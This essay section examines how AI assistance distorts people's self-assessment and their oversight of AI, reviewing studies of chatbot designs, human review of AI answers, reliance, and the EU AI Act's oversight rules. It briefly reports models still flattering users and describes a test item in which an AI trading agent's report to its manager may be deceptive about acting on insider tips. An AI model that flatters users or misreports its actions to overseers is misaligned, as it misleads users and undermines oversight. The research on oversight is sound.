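Both companies tell their models not to flatter. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, say the assistant shouldn't change its position just to agree with a user. When people ask for criticism of their work, it should act as a firm sounding board instead of handing out praise. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant.

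The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out flattery and even white lies. It also prohibits creating false impressions through selective framing, which seems to cover crediting a user with Claude's idea. The constitution permits reliance on Claude for work people can't do themselves, if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. It notes that some people who ask for code want to learn to program and others don't.

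These documents state what the companies want and aren't evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 after writing its rule against sycophancy, yet the model still gave people examples that confirmed their guesses. Even a model that doesn't flatter users can leave them overestimating their ability, because good help improves their results.

### Having users explain or try first

Designers can try to correct self-assessment by making users do some of the thinking, but a design that helps people learn doesn't necessarily help them judge what they have learned. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, for example, a tutor that gave hints did not measurably harm students' learning, but it seems to have left them too optimistic about their exams.

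Asking users to explain an answer in their own words should help with both, because people who can't explain something discover that they haven't understood it. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested this with a chatbot called Deep3. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly university students, to one of four versions:

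- The explaining version asked users to say what they had understood, and then gave feedback.
- The contrasting version presented counterarguments and asked about plausible wrong answers.
- The hinting version guided users step by step and kept the solution back until they had made an attempt.
- The standard version gave a full answer straight away.

Participants spent 6 to 8 minutes learning about an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes on a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

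Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 on average, but had the lowest grades in the study, with 1.90 out of 3 for the concept and 1.40 out of 4 for the puzzle. People who had to explain rated their understanding the lowest of any group, at 4.32, but scored 2.36 out of 3 for the concept. If a rating of 1 meant no marks and 5 meant full marks, the standard group would have overestimated its concept grade by about 28 points out of 100 and the explaining group by about 4.

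However, participants weren't predicting their marks. Someone can feel that they understand a concept well and still leave out a point on the marking scheme. The paper reports no statistical test of the gap between ratings and grades, so the claim that explaining improved self-assessment rests on comparing averages. Its discussion also compares the standard group's self-rating for the concept with its grade for the puzzle, which makes the mismatch look larger than it was for either task alone. The result is promising, but a proper test would ask people to predict their grade.

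A related design makes users try the task before the AI responds, so they can compare their own unaided work with the AI's. The best evidence that this affects self-assessment is still Ward's experiment in which people wrote down an answer before searching. For chatbots, *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) cites a study by Zhi and colleagues in which starting alone could improve people's critical thinking if they had enough time. That finding is about people's performance, not how they judged it.

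Trying first also affects how people divide the credit. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who came up with ideas before using a language model gave themselves more credit for the result, and the model less, than people who used the model first. One person who had used the model first said, "[I] didn't feel like I was writing the essay at all." Those who came up with ideas first may have been right to take more credit, since some said the AI had only elaborated on ideas they had already listed.

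### Contrasting answers and guided hints

A chatbot can also show its answer next to a plausible mistake and ask the user why one is better. Users who hold the mistaken view then see it challenged, whereas a plain answer might let them assume they had agreed with it all along. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's decision-making skills improved when an AI compared its choice with the one it predicted a person would make.

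Guided hints, by contrast, leave the next step to the user. The table shows how much higher grades were, in standard deviations, with each Deep3 design than with the standard chatbot. The *p*-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons, and only those below 0.05 count as significant.

| Design | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 0.74 (*p* = 0.073) | 0.70 (*p* = 0.097) |
| Contrasting | 0.32 (*p* = 0.970) | 0.74 (*p* = 0.080) |
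| Hinting | 0.56 (*p* = 0.254) | 1.14 (*p* = 0.002) |

The only clear improvement over the standard chatbot came from the hinting version on the puzzle. The other differences were in the same direction, and with about 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed real effects. But the three designs also gave much shorter answers than the standard chatbot and, unlike it, let users generate summaries and quizzes. Any of these differences could have contributed to the better grades. Users of the hinting version rarely pressed its buttons for a hint or a solution, so if the guidance helped, it was probably through the conversation itself.

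The argument for hints is therefore that they help people learn. Students who reach a solution through a series of hints may well believe they could have found it alone, as the Turkish students' ratings suggest. To test this, researchers would have to remove the hints, ask people to predict their score on a similar puzzle, and then give them the puzzle.

### Records of who wrote what

Displays that mark who contributed what give users a record to use instead of their fallible memory, without requiring them to think harder. Tuor's essay, which Claude helped write, demonstrates one by showing the human author's ideas in green and Claude's in blue. Green text makes up 28 percent of the characters.

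The essay also shows how such a display can fail, because a model judging whose idea something was can make the same errors as a person. Claude assigned the colours at first, and Tuor's published prompts include two corrections. Claude had failed to credit Tuor with the idea of colour-coding, and had credited Tuor with noticing a gap in the research that Claude had found. Tuor admits to being unsure how to divide the credit even with the full history.

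Records of people's AI use change what they believe about it, as Kim and colleagues' analysis of chat logs did. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories. These people had underestimated how often they let an AI make personal judgments for them, such as whether to leave a job. After seeing a report on their own use, many were surprised and said they intended to rely on AI for such judgments less often.

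Neither finding shows that a display makes people better judges of their ability. Maria could learn from a coloured draft that the chatbot wrote 60 percent of her report and still not know how well she would have written that part herself. The display should keep her from mistaking the chatbot's sentences for her own, and researchers could test this by repeating Zindulka and colleagues' memory experiment with and without the colours.

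### Extra work that users can skip

Most of these designs slow people down. Chen and Gero had 24 people do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six deliberately inconvenient ones. One made users draft their own answer before it replied, and another responded only with questions. Others required a prompt of at least 20 words, limited each reply to one sentence, or hid the reply after 15 seconds. The sixth blurred the reply unless users held down the keys 1, 2, 9 and 0 together.

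All six increased workload, the time tasks took and people's feeling of owning the text, but only some improved memory for it. Even holding down four keys strengthened the feeling of ownership. This occupied both hands and made copying impractical, so people probably wrote more of the text themselves, and the result may not mean that pointless effort is enough. Chen and Gero found that inconvenience helped when it kept people working on the answer, and hindered them when they had to concentrate on what the interface required.

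The drawbacks are less clear in the Deep3 study. Eleftheriou and colleagues describe the explaining version as more demanding, but ratings of overall workload, trust and user experience didn't differ significantly among the four versions. They also report that users of the explaining version finished the concept task faster than the standard group, but the difference is positive in their table, where positive values elsewhere mean increases. That would mean these users took longer.

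Users also avoid extra work when they can. The contrasting version presented about 2.5 quizzes per task, of which people answered about 0.8. Some users of the explaining version didn't realise that they were the ones being asked to explain. Making the steps compulsory would prevent users from missing or skipping them, but people outside an experiment can switch to an easier chatbot. Many would probably like a more flattering one too. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

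Eleftheriou and colleagues worry that a tool that makes people feel less capable will lose users, even if the feeling is accurate. Their sessions lasted at most 40 minutes before any interview, so they couldn't observe whether anyone would keep using such a tool for weeks.

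## What misjudged competence means for people who supervise AI

People whose job is to check an AI's work can't switch to an easier chatbot when the checking gets tedious, and if they misjudge their own competence, other people can be harmed. A doctor who signs off an AI's reading of a scan, or an engineer who approves AI-written code, may be wrong about how many of the AI's mistakes they would notice.

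At AI companies, this checking is now a large part of the job. In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. An engineer who tried to read all of it in the same reading time as before could spend only about a forty-fifth as long on each line. These figures don't show how much of the code people read closely or how many faults they miss.

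### From misjudging oneself to missing an error

The worry about supervisors rests on a chain of claims:

1. A supervisor adds safety by being right where the AI is wrong.
2. This takes the skill to find the error and a good sense of when to trust the AI.
3. Using AI can weaken the skill and distort the sense of when to trust it.
4. Supervisors who use AI therefore let through errors they would otherwise have caught.

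The first claim is close to arithmetic. A supervisor who approves a right answer leaves the result as it was, and one who overturns a right answer makes it worse. (Supervisors can be useful in other ways, for instance by giving the public somebody to complain to.)

The second claim involves self-assessment. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on models in which people's reliance on an AI depends on how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. If Maria overrates herself, she will overrule a chatbot that is usually more accurate than she is. If she underrates herself or overrates the chatbot, she will accept mistakes she had half noticed.

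Researchers have tested the third claim mostly on learners, with mixed results. Turkish students who practised with a plain chatbot did worse on the exam. Adenoma detection also fell among doctors who had started using AI, which hints that professionals can lose skill too. But people who took a logic test with AI overestimated their scores by about as much as people who took it without AI. For the fourth claim, no study seems to have measured what supervisors believe about their own ability and then counted the errors they missed.

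### How many of the AI's errors people catch

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the first claim. The researchers collected 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing an AI, such as whether an AI's report to its manager is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The 416 people they recruited online gave 35,613 judgments, three for each question in each of three conditions. In one condition, people worked alone. In another, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale, in random order. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers treated the three people who answered the same question in the same condition as a committee and took their most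 common answer.

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3 percent of the questions. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers per 1,000 questions.

| Per 1,000 questions | Committee alone | Committee shown Sonnet's candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong (347), committee right | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right (653), committee right | 498 | 546 |
| Committee right in total | 625 | 617 |

The candidate answers barely changed overall accuracy, but the committees that saw them corrected 56 fewer of Sonnet's errors and agreed with 48 more of its right answers. Only the corrections help someone who already has Sonnet's answer. The pattern was similar with Gemini, which erred on about 366 of every 1,000 questions. Committees working alone answered about 132 of these correctly. Committees working through Gemini's subtasks answered about 80 correctly, even though their overall accuracy was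 higher, at 64.5 percent compared with 62.5. People who worked through the subtasks also reported higher confidence.

Neither kind of committee beat Sonnet's score of 653 out of 1,000, so giving people the last word on every question would have made the results slightly worse. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet's answer and the committee's could raise the score to 780 with committees that worked alone, but only to 724 with committees that had seen the candidate answers. Nobody has found a reliable way to make that choice. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and answer source, and even the best selection rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

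People are still valuable as checkers because their mistakes differ from a model's. Correctness on each question had a correlation of 0.41 between human committees and a model, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On one set of robot tasks, committees working alone refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted. Sonnet's help seems to have made people more lenient on these tasks, since committee accuracy on detailed unsafe plans was 89.7 percent without help and 81.2 percent with Sonnet's candidate answers.

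These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate online studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so those who saw the AI's answers may have differed from those who didn't. The figures for the robot tasks are especially shaky because only 11 people supplied all the unaided judgments. The researchers also chose questions that models find hard, so the error rate of 347 in 1,000 is a poor guide to ordinary use. On some factual questions, they scored the models with web search switched on but gave people help from versions without it. Some of those people may have followed a wrong answer that the scored model would not have given.

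The study also didn't ask participants whose judgment an answer was, or how well they would have done alone. They could have lost these corrections even if they assessed themselves accurately. A person who knows that the AI is usually the better judge has good reason to follow it, but a committee of people who all do so no longer provides an independent check.

One of the paper's examples suggests that people sometimes defer without being convinced. An AI trading agent had bought shares after insider tips, and its report to its manager mentioned the tips but denied acting on them directly. The answer key classed the report as not deceptive because it disclosed the role of the tips, though one might dispute that. All three people who worked alone agreed with the key, with an average confidence of 67 percent. All three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers called the report deceptive, but their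 confidence averaged only 42 percent. A supervisor who defers while this unsure needs a rule for what to do when in doubt more than a better estimate of their own ability.

### Supervisors who trust themselves too much

Supervisors can also err by relying on an AI too little. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether people who overrate their performance reject good advice. They had 249 people answer two batches of six logic questions. People answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. By design, the AI was right on four questions in each batch and wrong on the other two. After each batch, people estimated how many of their final answers were right, so the study tested how well they judged their performance with the AI's help, not their ability without it.

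The table divides people by their estimates for the first batch.

| | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| First answer wrong, AI right: switched | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| First answer right, AI wrong: ended up right | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated themselves relied too little on the AI. They scored 45 percent, but would have scored 67 percent by copying all its answers. Their problem was switching answers at the wrong times, not just stubbornness, because they also abandoned most of their right answers when the AI contradicted them.

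The paper concludes that inflated self-assessment leads to under-reliance, but the causation could run the other way. Someone who rejects good advice scores lower, and a lower score makes any given self-estimate more likely to be an overestimate. This problem arises because He and colleagues used the same six answers to sort people and to compare them, which is known as "double-dipping" and is a known problem in research on the Dunning-Kruger effect.

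He and colleagues also gave some participants a tutorial between the two batches, with four questions, the right answers and explanations of any mistakes. Afterwards, the average error in people's estimates of their own scores fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions. Accuracy rose from 46 to 51 percent among those who had overestimated themselves, which was not a significant change, and fell from 73 to 55 percent among those who had underestimated themselves. The researchers suggest that the tutorial gave the second group an illusion of superiority over the AI. But both groups moved towards the overall average of 57 percent, which regression to the mean would produce even without a tutorial. On the second batch as a whole, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

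*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives cleaner evidence of under-reliance because it assigned people's level of skill at random. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors and had to reject defective items, shown as rectangles that tended to be longer than the intact ones. For half of the students, the lengths overlapped so much that they could sort at most about 69 percent of the items correctly by eye. An automatic aid flagged suspect items, and in one part of the experiment it was right 87 percent of the time.

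With that aid, the students with the harder task performed at the equivalent of about 84 percent correct. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the aid. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their abilities relative to the aid's. The students' ratings make this less certain. On average, the group with the harder task rated its ability at 4.5 out of 7, while students overall gave the accurate aid 5.4. The students with the harder task may well have known that the aid was better but not how much weight to give it.

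Koch cites work by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on an AI more rationally and got better joint results. That supports the second claim in the chain, but it doesn't mean supervisors should simply be more modest. More modesty would have helped an inspector use the accurate aid better, but it might have led someone judging robot plans to accept more of Sonnet's mistakes.

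### Court reviewers who caught most of the mistakes

In one careful experiment, AI help made reviewers of debt cases both faster and more accurate. If someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but staff are supposed to check first that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with a court in Los Angeles to build an assistant for this check, which they describe in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave a recommendation on whether a case met each of seven requirements.

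In a randomized experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases with or without the assistant. Averaged across the requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they were more accurate than either the assistant or the unaided students. Of 18 requests for more money than the original complaint allowed, they rejected 17, while the unaided students rejected 11. Their confidence rose by 2 points out of 100, which was not significant, so it didn't rise more than their accuracy.

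Several things could explain why these reviewers did better than Shi and colleagues' participants:

- **Evidence:** The assistant quoted the exact line or table in the filing that supported each recommendation, so students could check an answer faster than they could find one. Sonnet's rationales were arguments for its own answers.
- **Preparation:** The students had 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney, and worked through an explicit checklist.
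- **Time:** They could spend 10 minutes on a case, while staff at the court average about four.
- **Accuracy of the AI:** The assistant was wrong on about 7 percent of requirements, so leaning towards its answers usually helped.

Because the two studies differed in all these ways, they can't show which difference mattered most. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict, which makes the quotations a plausible cause.

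The court study is only a partial counterexample. Worledge and colleagues found that when the assistant was wrong, unaided students tended to get slightly more cases right, so the assistant seems to have led some reviewers into errors, as Sonnet did. The difference is that the assistant's errors were rare and reviewers resisted most of them, so the gains on other cases were larger than the loss. The balance might be worse in a court with only four minutes per case. But human review without AI was not a high standard to beat. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects that should have stopped the case, and the court had granted all six.

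### Approving without deciding

A supervisor who presses "approve" takes on responsibility for the outcome, whether or not they could have changed it. The evidence suggests that approving does little by itself to make supervisors feel in control. People who only confirmed a computer's heading for an aircraft felt less control than people who chose the heading themselves. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) likewise reports that people have no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they give a computer.

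People seem to feel more responsible for an outcome when they can choose between actions, even useless ones. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and people had seven seconds to pick one. An AI left all six available to one group and narrowed them to four, two or one for the other groups. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. People left with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

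The remaining options had looked plausible, so people could reasonably suspect they had picked the wrong one. Feeling responsible made sense given what they knew, but it didn't show that they could have prevented the crash. In the first nine emergencies, the AI's restrictions improved people's decisions only when it left them a single option. An employer who wanted both safe flights and an overseer who felt responsible would be tempted to add a second button that did nothing useful, the kind of pseudo-choice that Faas and colleagues warn against.

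Some overseers feel responsible for AI-assisted decisions because they think the AI can't be. In workshops on AI-assisted grading, described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), one participant said that somebody should be responsible for a grade and "we can't say it is the AI". Another felt safer because they could share the responsibility with the AI.

Douer and Meyer propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to such decisions:

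human share = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

*X* is the person's decision and *Y* is the aid's recommendation. *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the decision, which measures an onlooker's uncertainty about it, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty left after the onlooker sees the recommendation. The share is 0 if the person always follows the aid, because no uncertainty is left, and 1 if the person ignores it. The table compares the share that would have given the best results in the factory task with the share the students took.

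| Student's task | Aid | Best share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students' ratings of their own contribution rose and fell with their actual share across the four conditions. The students with the hard task and the accurate aid therefore seem to have had a fair idea of how much they were contributing, even though it was far more than they should have. But Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of figures before comparing them, so the comparison would not show whether students claimed too much in every condition.

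The measure captures influence even when that influence is worthless. Suppose an aid recommends rejecting half of all items, and an inspector overrules it on a random one in ten. The inspector's share of the influence comes to 47 percent, although the overruling only adds mistakes. A supervisor can therefore have real influence, perceive it accurately, and still make the results worse.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what human oversight should achieve for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can:

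- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, known as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene in its operation or stop it

When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other bodily features, two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

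These demands cover much of the second claim in the chain, but Article 14 warns only about relying on the AI too much, and the factory inspectors would have needed a warning about relying on it too little. Article 14 itself also doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. A person can have the authority to override a system, know about automation bias, and still not recognise a wrong answer. Faas and colleagues argue that a choice which can't affect the outcome shouldn't satisfy the law. By the same reasoning, an overseer who can't tell good output from bad has no meaningful choice, whatever controls the interface offers.

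### Testing the supervisor

An organisation can find out how well its supervisors perform without relying on their self-assessments. Suppose Maria's charity lets a chatbot draft replies to tenants and asks Maria to approve each one. Three checks would cover different parts of this process.

The first check is to plant errors. A colleague changes some of the drafts, for instance by giving the wrong deadline for an appeal, keeps a list, and stops any that Maria approves before they go out. The charity must also count how often she rejects good drafts, because someone who rejects everything catches every planted error. Review then reduces the total cost of mistakes if

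*e* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *K*

*e* is the chatbot's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that Maria corrects, and *f* is the share of good drafts that she spoils. *L* is the harm done by an error that gets through, and *K* is the harm done by spoiling a good draft. In Shi and colleagues' study, committees working alone corrected 127 errors per 1,000 questions and replaced 155 right answers with wrong ones. Letting them overrule Sonnet would therefore have helped only if an uncorrected error did at least 1.2 times as much harm as a spoiled answer. For committees that had seen Sonnet's candidate answers, it would have had to do at least 1.5 times as much.

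A handful of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often Maria catches mistakes. If she catches 8 out of 10, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 percent. The planted errors also have to resemble the chatbot's own, which are usually fluent and plausible. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, Maria may read more carefully than she normally would.

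The second check is an unaided test. Maria predicts how many letters she will get right, then answers them without the chatbot. Her score shows whether her skill is holding up, and the gap between her prediction and her score shows how accurately she judges it. The most useful letters to include are those the chatbot is known to get wrong, because overall accuracy hid the loss of corrections in Shi and colleagues' study.

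Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. On one set of factual questions, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven answers per question from people working unaided but only about three from people with AI help. A vote among more people is more accurate, and this imbalance alone reversed the apparent effect of AI help until the researchers noticed and removed the extra answers.

The third check is to have Maria record her own answer before she sees the chatbot's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains why this matters for measuring reliance. She has over-relied if she drops a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one, and under-relied if she keeps a wrong answer when the chatbot's is right. When the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether she would have relied on the chatbot. Without a recorded first answer, nobody can tell whether she approved the chatbot's answer because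 she already agreed with it or because she gave in to it.

Making a first judgment might also protect Maria's independence, because she can't copy an answer she hasn't seen. Shi and colleagues call this idea promising but didn't test it. In a study by He and colleagues, all participants answered before seeing the AI's advice. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, those who overestimated themselves ended up right only 27 percent of the time. Answering first evidently doesn't ensure that people keep a correct answer. The charity could therefore have a second person review each disagreement between Maria and the AI, instead of leaving her to settle it alone.

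An engineer facing 45 times as much code can't write their own version of every change before reading Claude's. It would be quicker to note, before reading the code, what the change should do, which files it should touch and which tests it should pass, and then compare the code with the note. The team could require this for a random sample of changes and for the riskiest ones. The random sample would give a fair estimate of how often the engineers' notes and the AI's code differ, but only later testing, or faults in use, would show which was right.
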